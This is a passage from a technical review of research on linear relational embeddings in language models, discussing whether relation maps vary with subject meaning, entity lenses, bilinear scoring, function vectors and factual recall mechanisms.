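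$$L(s) = 1.25 + 1.5(s - 1)$$

This is a one-number version of the local maps that Hernandez and colleagues average. At a distance $d$ from the reference subject, it misses the true value by

$$F(1 + d) - L(1 + d) = 0.25d^2$$

The error is 0.06 at a distance of 0.5, 0.25 at a distance of 1, and 1.0 at a distance of 2. If a wrong token becomes the top prediction once the error passes 0.3, the approximation holds until $0.25d^2 = 0.3$, or a distance of about 1.1. For a subject with that margin, the map's prediction switches abruptly from the right token to the wrong one at that distance.

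The decline becomes gradual when we average over subjects with different margins. A subject with margin $m$ keeps its answer up to a distance of $2\sqrt{m}$, which is 0.45 for a margin of 0.05 and 1.8 for a margin of 0.8. If the margins are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of subjects with the right answer at distance $d$ is

$$1 - 0.25d^2 \quad \text{for } d \le 2$$

That gives 94% at a distance of 0.5, 75% at 1, 44% at 1.5 and 0% at 2. A smooth curve of average faithfulness against similarity can therefore occur even if faithfulness changes abruptly for each subject. It could even occur if the model switches between two maps, as long as different subjects cross the boundary at different distances.

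The example also combines the two factors of McCoy and colleagues. Similarity keeps the error small, and accurate retrieval goes with a wide margin. If the model knows the colour of a fire engine very well, it might still answer correctly despite an error that would change its answer for an obscure fruit.

Averaging over several reference subjects, as LREs do, doesn't remove the curvature. With references at $s = 0.5$ and $s = 1.5$, the slopes are 1.25 and 1.75, and their mean is again 1.5. But the averaged constant is too low, so the error becomes $0.25d^2 + 0.0625$, where $d$ is the distance from the midpoint. With references at 0 and 2, the error is $0.25d^2 + 0.25$. The constant part of the error, which all test subjects share, grows as the reference subjects differ more, so mixing fruits and vehicles doesn't solve the problem.

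However, another straight line can fit better than the tangent. Raising the tangent by $0.125D^2$ halves its largest error over subjects within a distance $D$ on either side. If errors of 0.3 are tolerable in both directions, the raised line works up to a distance of about 1.5. A relation may thus look less linear than it is because researchers used a Jacobian. This may partly explain why the trained probe of Valer and colleagues did so much better than the Jacobian method on tense in Gemma.

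In GPT-J, the distance $d$ is a vector of 4,096 numbers, and $F$ may be strongly curved in one direction and almost straight in another. Two subjects can be far apart and still share a local map if $F$ is straight between them. An error matters only if it changes the order of the top tokens.

### The objection that any smooth function would do this

The calculation above does not involve meaning. A linear approximation to a curved $F$ gets worse with distance, as a tangent to a hillside does. Since things with similar meanings tend to have hidden states that are close together, this curvature is enough to make transfer fall as similarity falls. A transformer has many nonlinear parts, so it would be odd to find no such effect.

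I think this objection has to be taken seriously, because the published abstracts contain nothing that rules it out.

 As they stand, they count against a strictly fixed map but say little about the role of meaning.

The finding would mean more if similarity predicted transfer among subjects whose hidden states are equally far from the reference. For example, a lime and a traffic light might be equally far from a banana in GPT-J's hidden states. The banana's map should then work better on the lime if maps change with meaning, but general curvature gives no reason to expect this. If McCoy and colleagues measured similarity by cosines between GPT-J's own hidden states, their result comes close to restating that a tangent is most accurate near the point where it touches the curve. Human ratings of similarity would make a stronger case, provided that the analysis also controlled for distance.

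A map that follows meaning should also be similar for things of the same kind. One simple version is

$$W(s) = (1 - v)\,W_{\text{fruit}} + v\,W_{\text{vehicle}}$$

where $v$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the subject is like a vehicle. The local maps at a bus, a taxi and a fire engine would then nearly agree, and a map estimated from vehicles would work on other vehicles. If vehicles instead do badly with every map, including their own, the trouble lies elsewhere. Rohweder and colleagues, for instance, suggest that linear decodability depends largely on what the subject's representation already carries.

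The amount of curvature also matters. If the coefficient in the example were 0.01 instead of 0.25, the tangent would hold up to a distance of about 5.5. When all the subjects of a relation lie within that range, one fixed map describes the function well even though it is curved. The way the error grows with distance could also help researchers separate curvature from noise in the estimate, because the error from noise is proportional to $d$, while the error from curvature grows with $d^2$ and remains however many reference subjects they add.

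### Exact maps that hold for one input

There is good evidence that a transformer's linear description varies from input to input. In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, the later version of the paper on locally linear mappings, Golden (2025) writes every operation in a transformer as $A(x) \cdot x$, where the matrix $A(x)$ depends on the input $x$. For example, normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its spread. The Swish function, common in MLPs, multiplies a number by a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on that number. Attention takes a weighted sum of vectors, with weights that depend on those vectors.

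The matrices that Golden gets by freezing these factors for one prompt are even more precise in this version, with a relative error below $10^{-13}$, but the one-number example shows why that isn't evidence of linearity. We can rewrite the function as

$$F(s) = (1 + 0.25s) \cdot s$$

Freezing the factor in brackets at $s = 1$ gives a multiplier of 1.25, which reproduces $F(1) = 1.25$ exactly. At $s = 2$, the frozen multiplier gives 2.5 and the tangent gives 2.75, while the true value is 3. At other points near $s = 1$, the frozen map is less accurate than the tangent because it leaves out the change in the factor.

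In some older image networks, a whole region of inputs shares one exact linear map. Golden argues that transformers have no such regions, and that the frozen matrices become extremely different a short distance away because the function is so curved. That claim is about the vectors of input tokens. An LRE instead starts from a middle layer, after enrichment, and holds the rest of the prompt constant, so the computation it approximates may be much less curved.

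Meaning could alter a relation's map through the frozen factors. If a gate in an MLP opens for vehicles and stays shut for fruits, whatever passes through it affects the output for a fire engine but not for a banana. The two subjects then have different local maps, even though the network's weights are the same.

In a small pilot, Golden also applied the matrices from one prompt to another. For "The Golden Gate", the models predict "Bridge". Golden computed the matrices for that phrase up to an intermediate layer and blended their output into the processing of unrelated prompts. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, and Llama 3.1 8B continued a sentence about a trip to Arizona by placing a Golden Gate Bridge in the Grand Canyon. The matrices reproduced content from their original prompt, whereas an LRE for capitals gives the right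 capital for most countries not used to estimate it. Because a transformer's linear descriptions generally vary so much, the success of some LREs is the more surprising result.

### Scores that depend on subject and object together

An LRE takes in a subject and puts out a prediction of the object. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, instead looked for a rule that takes in both and scores how well they fit:

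$$f_r(s, o) = s^{\top} M_r\, o$$

Here $M_r$ is a matrix for the relation, and the score should be 1 for a true triplet and 0 for a false one. The rule is called bilinear because it is linear in either the subject or the object when the other is held constant. The subject and object interact, since the effect of changing the subject depends on the object.

Kim and colleagues studied the reversal curse, the failure of a model that has learned "A is the parent of B" to infer that B is the child of A. They trained small transformers, with about 206 million parameters, only on facts about 1,000 invented families of ten people, using eight relations such as husband and daughter. For half of the families, they withheld every fact about fathers and mothers, which a model could work out from the other facts. All 27 models learned the training facts perfectly. Those trained with little weight decay,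 a penalty that keeps weights small, failed on the withheld facts, but some trained with more weight decay got nearly all of them right.

The researchers then compared one model that had failed with one that had succeeded. In the successful model, the bilinear rule picked the right person more than 95% of the time in the middle layers. LREs and a simpler rule that adds a constant vector to the subject stayed near or below 33%, the score expected from guessing at random among the three candidates in the right family. In the failed model, all three rules did badly.

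The successful model's matrices also behaved like the relations they represented. Swapping the rows and columns of the matrix for "husband" gave a usable matrix for "wife", and multiplying the matrices for "husband" and "mother" gave one for "father". When the researchers edited a fact about a marriage, models with a stronger bilinear structure were better at updating the facts that followed from it.

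This is good evidence that subject and object interact, but not that the map changes with the subject's meaning. The rule applies the same $M_r$ to every subject's hidden state and compares the result, $s^{\top}M_r$, with each candidate object. An LRE followed by the unembedding has much the same form, because the score of a token with unembedding vector $u$ is $u \cdot (Ws + b)$. The main differences are that Kim and colleagues compared hidden states from the same layer and fitted $M_r$ to 1,250 people, while the LRE used Jacobians from ten examples. (They had also tried 100 and 500.) So the low LRE scores may again show that a relation can have a fixed matrix that the Jacobian method misses.

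The subjects are also all invented people, so the experiment can't show what happens when subjects differ as much as fruits and vehicles do. Kim and colleagues leave open whether large pretrained models contain bilinear structures and think it unlikely that all knowledge has a single geometry.

### Relation vectors mixed to suit a word pair

A model's representation of a relation may depend on the words that illustrate it. To complete the analogy "blindness is to sight as poverty is to what?", the model has to infer the relation from "blindness" and "sight". *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-Tuned Function Vectors* (Kang, Wu and Lu, 2026) introduces a method that makes this step explicit.

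A function vector is a list of numbers that represents a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. Researchers obtain it by summing the average outputs of about ten attention heads while the model reads examples of the task. Adding the vector to a hidden state makes the model perform the task without examples. Kang and colleagues improved these vectors by training them on a few word pairs while leaving the model's weights unchanged. When given no examples, GPT-J's accuracy on simple relations was 5% with no vector, 54% with the original vectors and 87% with the trained ones. The trained vectors also raised the correlation between human judgements and GPT-J's internal measure of which word pairs have similar relations, from 0.42 to 0.79 in one dataset and from 0.61 to 0.83 in another.

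For analogies, they mixed the vectors of 118 relations. They added each relation's vector $v_z$ to the model in turn and recorded how probable it made "sight" after "blindness". After a further trained adjustment, these probabilities became the weights $w_z$ of a composite vector:

$$v_C = \sum_z w_z v_z$$

They then added $v_C$ to the model as it completed the second pair. Their test set had 40 near analogies, such as "furnace is to coal as woodstove is to wood", and 40 far ones, such as "furnace is to coal as stomach is to food". The table shows how often the right word was among the model's top five predictions.

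| Model | Near, model alone | Near, with composite vector | Far, model alone | Far, with composite vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50.0% | 58.5% | 22.5% | 44.5% |
| GPT-J | 75.0% | 78.0% | 42.5% | 61.0% |
| LLaMA-2 | 77.5% | 74.5% | 60.0% | 74.5% |

Without the composite vector, all three models did much worse when the second pair was far in meaning from the first, which resembles the similarity effect that McCoy and colleagues report. The vector closed about half of this gap in GPT-2 and GPT-J and all of it in LLaMA-2. It depends only on the first pair, so it is the same for woodstove and for stomach. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from working out which relation is meant, and less from applying it to a distant word. Scores varied by up to about 12 points between runs, so the exact size of the remaining gap is uncertain. Kang and colleagues also suspect that models solve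 near analogies partly by association, without using the relation much.

Their discussion raises another difficulty in showing that a map changes with meaning. The relation between a whole and its part covers a hand and a finger, an army and a soldier, and an hour and its seconds. These may be three relations under one name. If each had its own fixed map, an LRE estimated from body parts would fail on armies, and the map would seem to change with the meaning of the subject. "Has colour" might have the same problem, since a banana's colour comes from its biology and a fire engine's from a convention.

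Interventions transfer better between closely related relations. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) tested interventions on attention heads across 19 subtypes of relation in four families (association, attribute, part-whole and taxonomy). Compared with the average for the target relation, transfer was slightly worse from a different family (−0.054), slightly better from the same family (+0.069) and much better within the same subtype (+0.512). Most of the benefit appeared only within the same subtype, which fits a set of fairly specific relations at least as well as a smooth gradient. But these comparisons are between relations, while the question about bananas and fire engines concerns subjects within one relation.

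Models may also use more than one procedure for the same kind of question. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) studies two-step questions, such as asking for the capital of the country in which a landmark stands. In some cases the intermediate answer (the country) appears inside the model before the capital does, while in others the model appears to compute the capital directly. The direct procedure dominates where a linear map from the input to the answer exists. If a model used different procedures for different subjects of one relation, an LRE could work on some subjects and fail on others without any gradual change in the map.

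## The view that linearity comes from the subject's representation

Rohweder and colleagues measured the faithfulness of LREs in OLMo 3 7B, a model with public training data, and found 87.5% for a country's capital but 7.5% for a person's father. They argue that this gap comes mostly from how the model represents the subjects, rather than from one relation being more linear than the other. By the middle layers, the hidden state of "France" already makes "Paris" prominent, so a linear map only has to extract it. The hidden state of a typical celebrity contains little about the father for a linear map to extract.

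If they are right, it should be possible to predict where LREs work without fitting one, and even without asking the model the question.

### The entity lens

They make this prediction with the entity lens, which adapts the Jacobian lens of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The Jacobian lens averages Jacobians over many unrelated prompts to find the words that a hidden state tends to make a model produce. The entity lens instead uses only the prompt "{} is known for", filled in with an entity's name, and averages over entities of one type, such as countries or people.

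Its formula comes from the LRE. If $J_i$ is the Jacobian at reference subject $s_i$, the LRE is

$$\mathrm{LRE}(s) = \operatorname{mean}_i F(s_i) + \beta\, \operatorname{mean}_i J_i (s - s_i)$$

The first term is the model's average output for the reference subjects, so it is the same for every $s$. The entity lens drops it and takes its Jacobians from the neutral prompt instead of a prompt about capitals or fathers:

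$$L_{\text{contrastive}}(s) = \operatorname{mean}_i J_i (s - s_i)$$

The factor $\beta$ is no longer needed, because multiplying every token's score by the same number doesn't change their order. This contrastive form subtracts whatever the reference entities have in common with the subject. With Spain and Italy as references, "Europe" would fade from the reading for Russia, while "vodka" and "Kremlin" would remain. A plain form leaves out the subtraction:

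$$L_{\text{plain}}(s) = \operatorname{mean}_i J_i s$$

The subtraction can remove the answer. Rohweder and colleagues applied both forms to 61 French speakers and measured the rank of the token "French". In the contrastive form, the median rank was 47 with eight non-French references, 115 with four French and four non-French references, and 665 with eight French references. In the plain form, it stayed between 55 and 82. They prefer the plain form for this reason, although their main result uses the contrastive form.

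To test the lens on a relation, they gave the model eight worked examples and a new subject, and recorded the first token of its answer. They then applied the lens to the same subject under the neutral prompt and noted where that token ranked. The relation's score is the negative of the median log rank across subjects, so higher is better. They read the lens at layer 17, about halfway through the model, for every relation.

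They ran this on the 28 relations in Hernandez and colleagues' collection whose subjects are named entities. They left out relations whose subjects are verbs or adjectives, because "is known for" makes little sense after those. The lens score had a rank correlation of 0.7355 with LRE faithfulness, and the plain form had one of 0.765, where 1 would mean that both measures put the relations in the same order.

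The table converts some of their scores back into typical ranks.

| Relation (OLMo 3 7B) | Typical rank of the answer in the lens | LRE faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Country to largest city | 6 | 0.92 |
| Country to capital | 7 | 0.88 |
| Country to language | 17 | 1.00 |
| Country to currency | 31,000 | 0.40 |
| Athlete to sport | 17 | 0.95 |
| Person to occupation | 550 | 0.71 |
| Person to university | 24,000 | 0.59 |
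| Person to father | 5,100 | 0.07 |

The first four rows have the same kind of subject, yet currency does far worse than the others, so linearity can't be a property of the subject alone. The lens isn't given the question, but its score depends on the answer, which depends on the relation. The correlation supports the claim that a linear map works for a given pair of subject type and attribute when the model has made that attribute prominent in subjects of that type.

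To check that the lens measures prominence, Rohweder and colleagues let the model write freely about each subject, starting from phrases such as "{} is best known for", and counted how often the right object came up. A city's country appeared 96% of the time, a person's father 11% and a superhero's arch-enemy 6%. Across 14 relations, this rate correlated at 0.57 with how often the object was in the lens's top five.

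### How well the prediction holds up

A relation could score well on both measures just because its answers are easy to guess, as they are when many subjects share an object. The number of subjects that share an object, called object cardinality, ranges from 1 for capitals to 189 for the continents of landmarks. It had a correlation of only 0.36 with faithfulness and almost none with the lens score, and controlling for it raised the main correlation slightly, to 0.757. Controlling for token frequency as well gave a correlation of 0.784, so common answer tokens didn't explain the result either. The correlation also stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when the researchers removed any one type of subject, such as people.

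Cardinality does explain the worst misfits. LREs for the gender of a name, a person's university and a landmark's continent were 24 to 29 percentage points more faithful than the lens predicted. A name isn't "known for" its gender, but with only two possible answers, a weak signal in the hidden state is enough to pick the right one. LREs for fathers, mothers and CEOs were 26 to 38 points less faithful than predicted. These relations have hundreds of possible answers, and nearly every answer belongs to only one subject.

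The university relation does not fit the pattern because faithfulness is measured only on first tokens, and OLMo's first token is "University" for 54 of the 91 people. A map that produced "University" for everyone would match the model 59% of the time, which is the faithfulness reported for this relation. The map may therefore contain no information about where anyone studied. In 6 of the 47 relations in the full collection, more than a quarter of the distinct objects share a first token with another object. The share is 61% for mothers and 58% for fathers.

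Tokenization also nearly undermined the main result. OLMo's tokenizer splits a year into a space followed by digits, so the LREs for presidents' birth and election years at first scored 100% because both the map and the model produced a space. Rohweder and colleagues moved the space into the prompt, and the scores fell to 74% and 79%. Without this correction to two of the 28 relations, the headline correlation would have been 0.416.

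They chose the LRE's layer and $\beta$ separately for each relation, from 36 combinations, using the same subjects on which they report faithfulness. The faithfulness scores are therefore in-sample and probably too high, especially for relations with only about 20 subjects. They acknowledge this. The tuning doesn't obviously create a correlation with the lens, which wasn't tuned this way, but it adds noise to the LRE's scores.

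The correlation is also weaker in other models. With the contrastive form, it was 0.69 in Gemma 2 9B, 0.66 in Mistral 7B, 0.55 in Qwen3.8 27B and 0.43 in GPT-J. In Qwen3 8B Base, it was 0.34 with the original prompt and rose to 0.66 when the researchers put a line break before the entity's name. Hidden states at the very start of a text can be abnormally large, which is a technical reason for the change, but the researchers looked for a reason because the first result was poor. In the same model, converting the subject's hidden state into token scores without any Jacobian predicted faithfulness better (0.79) than the lens did.

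A more serious weakness of this view is that, within a relation, the lens mostly doesn't predict which countries or people an LRE gets right. It should if linearity depends on what each subject's representation contains. Rohweder and colleagues correlated the answer's rank in the lens with its rank in the LRE's output across the subjects of each relation. The correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.66, with a median of 0.235.

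They attribute the low correlations to problems in the data, including weak first tokens and confused names. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the top token in the lens was "whistlebl", apparently because the model associates the surname with a law firm known for whistleblowing work. For the actor Barry Sobel, the lens gave "Jewish" and "Holocaust", which fit the rabbi Henry Sobel. For the star rho01 Cnc, it gave "machining", since CNC also stands for computerized numerical control. These faults are real, and they fit the lowest correlations, which come from universities and occupations. But the median over all relations is low too, and nobody has yet rerun the analysis on cleaner data.

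### How one vector can hold many answers

On this view, a single vector holds many attributes of the subject, such as a country's capital, currency and language, so there must be a mechanism that retrieves only the requested one. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes such a mechanism, in which the subject's vector is the sum of its attributes' vectors and a small MLP uses the relation to select one of them.

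Suppose the first two numbers of a fruit's vector encode its colour, with yellow as (1, 0) and red as (0, 1), and the next two encode its taste, with sweet as (1, 0) and sour as (0, 1). Then

$$\text{lemon} = (1, 0, 0, 1), \qquad \text{cherry} = (0, 1, 1, 0)$$

Let a question about colour set a gate $g = (1, 1, 0, 0)$ and a question about taste set $g = (0, 0, 1, 1)$. The MLP computes

$$y_k = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_k + g_k - 1)$$

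where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. For the lemon and the colour question, this gives (1, 0, 0, 0), which is yellow. For the taste question, it gives (0, 0, 0, 1), which is sour.

The MLP is nonlinear, because the effect of the subject depends on the question. But once the question is fixed, the gate is fixed too, and the MLP applies a linear map that keeps two numbers and deletes the other two. That map is the same for lemons, cherries and fire engines if the model stores their colours in the same place. A nonlinear network can therefore have one fixed linear map for each relation.

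In this example each attribute has its own slots. Real attributes can share slots, as long as their directions are close enough to right angles for a map to separate them. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that for $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, vectors whose length grows as $R \log N$ are sufficient, so for a fixed number of relations, doubling the number of subjects adds a fixed amount to the length.

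They also trained a one-layer transformer on random facts about 4,096 subjects, to see whether ordinary training finds this solution. The model could memorise up to 16 relations with subject vectors of 128 numbers. When they froze the subject vectors at random values, so that the facts had to be stored in the other weights, the model needed vectors of 512 numbers to memorise 16 relations. One linear map per relation recovered almost every attribute from the trained vectors.

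In the most telling test, Ravfogel and colleagues froze the trained network, replaced all the facts with new random ones, and computed new subject vectors that encoded them in the same format. The network still answered a substantial share of the new questions correctly, so it must have learned a general way of selecting an attribute, not just a list of answers.

The network's mistakes also fit this account. When its vectors had only 24 to 48 numbers, 78% to 84% of its errors were correct answers for the same subject but a different relation, as if it had answered "sour" when asked for the colour of a lemon. By chance, 0.37% of errors would be of this kind.

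The facts were random, so no two subjects were alike in the way a lemon and a lime are, and the experiment can't show what happens as subjects become less similar. The evidence from pretrained models is also only correlational. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden states of subjects in five such models. On a benchmark drawn from Wikipedia, which they ran on three models, the probes ranked the first token of the correct answer highest for 53–55% of facts, compared with 14–18% for always guessing a relation's most common answer. The probes did best about three quarters of the way through the layers, as one would expect if enrichment puts the attributes there.

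Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) provide some causal evidence from a pretrained model, Gemma 2 2B, in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features out of many thousands, and grouped features that were active together across layers. They found a group for each of ten countries and for each of three relations (capital, currency and language). When they switched off the features for China and strengthened those for Nigeria, the model's answer to a question about China's capital became "Abuja". Swapping the country worked 96% of the time, swapping the relation 93%, and swapping both at once 90%.

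The features for China were the same whether the question was about its capital or its currency. Most of them were active from the first layer, while the features for relations were concentrated in later layers. One would expect this if the model first describes the subject and then selects from the description. For relations between verbs, such as synonym or past tense, the swaps worked much less often (48%, 23% and 19%), so the separation may not hold for all relations.

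### Exchanging the parts of a map

If linearity comes mostly from the subject's hidden state, a map estimated for one relation should be partly usable for another. Rohweder and colleagues tested this by combining the constant $b$ from one relation's LRE with the subject part $\beta W s$ from another's.

The experiment used 24 athletes and 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city, so that the two questions about each country have different answers. The table shows how often the combination gave the right object.

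| Relation of the constant | Own subject part | Subject part from the paired relation | Plain entity lens as subject part | Constant alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital (22) | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Largest city (22) | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Playing position (24) | 19 | 21 | 18 | 7 |
| Sport (24) | 22 | 21 | 21 | 6 |

When a matrix $W$ estimated from questions about the largest city was combined with the constant $b$ for capitals, it produced as many capitals as the $W$ estimated from questions about capitals. So for these pairs, the information about which question to answer is mostly in $b$, and $W$ passes on information from the subject's representation. But the questions in these pairs are similar in meaning. Using a $W$ estimated from questions about currency gave 6 capitals and 5 largest cities. About half of what $W$ does for capitals therefore depends on estimating it from a similar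 kind of question.

The experiment also shows that the figure of 87.5% is optimistic. The model gave the correct capital for all 22 countries, but the intact LRE reproduced only 12 of them. The LRE was right for 7 of the 9 countries in the original collection and 5 of the 13 that the researchers had added, which appear less often in text. For Morocco and Ivory Coast, its output was "Paris".

Christ and colleagues applied whole maps from one relation to questions about another. When they extended the original collection to 79 relations, chosen so that some would share a property, the relations about gender still overlapped. The gender maps were interchangeable, with scores of around 0.65 in every combination, and the map for occupations scored higher on characteristics than the map for characteristics did. The maps for the inside and outside colours of fruit also worked about equally well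 on each other's questions, though neither scored much above 0.3.

They conclude that these maps extract properties, such as gender or country, rather than represent particular relations. One map can find the country of both a capital city and a dish because both hidden states contain a country in a form that the map can extract. Cities and dishes otherwise have little in common, so this is some evidence against the idea that maps change with the subject's meaning. The overlap in country is also better evidence than the overlap in gender, because there are many possible countries.

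Some maps are interchangeable for reasons unrelated to properties. One group includes the maps from a computer chip to its maker and from a theorem to the mathematician it is named after. In these relations, the subject often contains the answer, as in "Intel Core" or "Gauss's lemma", so the map only has to copy it.

The maps are also very compressible. The matrices for the 47 original relations in GPT-J have 788 million entries in total. Christ and colleagues replaced them with one trained structure that projects every subject's hidden state onto a small set of directions, applies a small matrix that depends on the relation, and projects the result back. Versions with fewer than a million parameters scored higher than the original maps, though they were tested on the same facts they were trained on. If every relation uses the same few directions of the subject's hidden state, most of the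 computation is common to all relations, even those that seem unrelated.

However, the structure couldn't produce a map for a new relation unless that relation was so close to a known one that the known map would already work. It did much better with arithmetic. After training on relations such as "plus 6", it produced maps for new operations with a mean score of 0.96.

The relation still contributes something that the subject can't supply. Models readily name a country for a made-up building, even though its hidden state contains no stored country. Lu and colleagues also found that wrong answers about real subjects were more often of the right kind for more linear relations, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.82. A model might name the wrong real company as the maker of a product, but invent a person called Salomon Menuhin as the father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin. This fits the finding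 that the constant holds much of the relation, since a constant can push the output towards companies in general whatever the subject is.

The effect of wording that Valer and colleagues saw in Gemma's early layers supports the same conclusion. Their probe read the hidden state of the sentence on its own, so the effect must come from how the model handles the question.

### Where the attributes come from

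A model learns from its training text which attributes to add to a subject. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* counts how often the subjects and objects of factual relations occur together in the data used to train two OLMo models and GPT-J. The paper's main measure of linearity, edit success, had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the subject and object occur together, 0.66 with how often the subject occurs, and 0.59 with how often the object occurs.

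In OLMo 7B, relations whose subjects and objects appeared together an average of at least 1,000 times nearly always had an edit success above 90%. The threshold was about 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo 1B. It didn't matter when in training a relation passed the threshold.

A natural explanation is that each text that mentions France and Paris together trains the early layers to add a little more of "Paris" to "France". The study didn't measure this, but its exceptions are consistent with this explanation. Stars and their constellations appear together only about 21 times on average. OLMo 7B still names the right constellation 84% of the time when given examples, but edit success for that relation is just 44%. The model seems to retrieve these facts in a way that one linear map can't capture.

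Frequency is only a partial explanation. Rohweder and colleagues did similar counts for OLMo 3 and found that faithfulness had a correlation of 0.46 with how often subject and object occur in the same document, 0.57 with the object's frequency, and 0.14 with the subject's. All three are below the lens's 0.7355, so the hidden state is more informative than these counts. However, the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because one is about edits and the other about faithfulness.

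Linear structure also affects what a model can learn next. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, took relations that models had already learned and replaced the answers with arbitrary animals. For example, they replaced Europe with "crab" and Asia with "zebra", so Paris was paired with "crab". They trained a model on these pairs for some of the subjects, presenting them as facts about emblems in a novel and never mentioning continents. They then tested it on subjects left out of training, such as Munich. A model can answer "crab" for Munich only if it groups Munich with Paris using something it already represents about both.

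Before this training, they had measured how well a linear probe could read the original answer, such as the continent, from each subject's hidden state. In each of 11 models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, they compared this with accuracy on new subjects across 70 relations and found correlations between 0.87 and 0.92. The correlations were still between 0.70 and 0.82 after they controlled for how well the model recalled the original facts, how many answers and training subjects the relation had, and how common the subjects were in text. In the one model where they tried replacing the animals with words from 13 other categories, it made almost no difference.

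Recall was a weaker predictor, at 0.63 to 0.74, and much of that came from its overlap with linearity. So a model may state a set of facts reliably and still be unable to build on them. The errors also matched the probe's guesses more often than the original model's own. When a model chose the wrong animal, Mehri and Schütze looked up which original answer that animal stood for. The probe's top three guesses included that answer for 21.5% of the errors, against 8.8% when they shuffled the wrong answers between subjects. The original model's top three included it for 11.5%, against 7.3% when shuffled.

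Linear readability predicts behaviour in a task that never mentions the original relation, so it is hard to dismiss as an artefact of the method. But the evidence is still correlational, because nobody made a relation more or less linear and then checked whether learning changed. In at least one of the prompts, the relation also comes before the subject, as in "By number of inhabitants, Kiruna falls in", so the hidden state of "Kiruna" may already reflect the question.

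### Similar subjects carry similar attributes

McCoy and colleagues found that relations generalise better between subjects with similar meanings. That could happen even if the LRE reads colour from every subject in the same way.

Suppose we estimate a colour map from eight fruits, most of them yellow. The constant term then gives yellow a score of 2 and red a score of 1. The subject part adds $3\alpha$ to the score of the true colour, where $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly the subject's hidden state encodes its colour.

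| Subject | True colour | $\alpha$ | Score for yellow | Score for red | Map's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | Yellow | 0.9 | 4.7 | 1 | Yellow |
| Cherry | Red | 0.8 | 2 | 3.4 | Red |
| Pencil | Yellow | 0.2 | 2.6 | 1 | Yellow |
| Brick | Red | 0.2 | 2 | 1.6 | Yellow |

The map uses the same matrix and constant for every subject, but it is right about both fruits and wrong about the brick. It does well on fruits because people often mention their colours, so the hidden states for fruits carry colour strongly. Fruits are also more likely to have the same colours as the reference fruits, and the constant helps when they do. The map is right about the pencil mainly because the pencil happens to be yellow.

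Rohweder and colleagues' data contain a hint of this second effect. They estimated the constant for playing positions from each of 500 random sets of athletes, and constants from sets with more soccer players gave fewer right answers (correlation −0.32). The test athletes included relatively few hockey players and more baseball players than the pool, so a constant that leaned towards soccer positions was probably a poor match for them.

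If the full model outputs "red" for "brick", it must compute the colour in some way that the linear map misses, perhaps by retrieving it in later layers. The model's local map at "brick" may then differ from its local map at "cherry", but the difference would be due to how prominent the colour is rather than to bricks and cherries being different kinds of thing. The map estimated from fruits should therefore work well for a fire engine, whose colour people often mention, and badly for an obscure fruit. If the map changed with meaning, we would expect the opposite.

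This explanation would also account for the other factor McCoy and colleagues report, accurate retrieval, since a model should recall prominent attributes more easily. Its weak point is that the similarity effect concerns differences between subjects of the same relation, where the entity lens is least predictive, with a median correlation of 0.235. McCoy and colleagues also used GPT-J, which has the lowest correlation between lens and faithfulness of the seven models Rohweder and colleagues tested.

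## Relations between similar things: word forms, synonyms and opposites

So far, similarity has meant similarity between the subjects of different triplets, such as a lime and a banana. The subject and object of a single triplet can also be similar, as "walk" and "walked" are. Many relations between word forms are very linear, but the relation between synonyms is not, even though synonyms are about as similar as two words can be. Synonyms therefore don't fit the expectation that relations between similar things are the most linear, which rests on the idea that a map is simpler when its output resembles its input.

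### Word forms

Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, applied the Jacobian method to the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. The relations fall into four groups of ten: inflection (walk, walked), derivation (teach, teacher), encyclopedic facts (countries and their capitals) and lexical relations (synonyms, opposites, wholes and parts). For each relation, Xia and Kalita estimated a map in GPT-J from eight pairs and measured its faithfulness on the remaining pairs.

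Leaving out the constant gives the strictly linear map $Ws$, which was faithful 90% of the time across 14 relations between word forms, compared with 95% for the full LRE. On other kinds of relations, the figures were 40% and 61%. The pattern was similar in Llama 7B and was not limited to English. For plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, the strictly linear map scored 56% and the full LRE 68%. For the colours of things, they scored 19% and 70%.

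The constant helps with colours, because many things share a few colours, but it helps little with plurals, where every noun has its own answer. Relations that add a prefix are exceptions that fit this explanation, because they did need the constant and their answers mostly start with the same few tokens. The answers for adjectives with "un-" have only 7 different first tokens, compared with 47 for plurals. "Unhappy" is almost as similar to "happy" as "happiness" is, so similarity doesn't explain why the "un-" relation needs a constant and the "-ness" relation doesn't.

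Shared spelling may inflate some of these scores. Faithfulness depends only on the first token, so when the tokenizer splits a word after its stem, a map that only repeats the stem gets full credit. For adjectives and their "-ness" nouns, the map's top prediction was the full noun in 7 cases and a bare stem in 35. For verbs and their "-tion" nouns, it was the full noun in 23 cases and a stem in 11. But for plurals, all 42 predictions were the full correct form, including "children" for "child" and "women" for "woman", which the map couldn't produce by copying.

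Xia and Kalita report that simply adding a fixed vector to the hidden state does not reproduce word forms. Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz (2025) seem to find the opposite in *Vocab Diet*. Using the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer of Llama 3 8B, they averaged the difference between base words and their past-tense forms. They added this average to the vector for a base word such as "walk", inserted the result into a neutral prompt, and checked whether the model wrote "walked". This method worked for 71% of past tenses and 92% of plurals, but only 31% of derived words.

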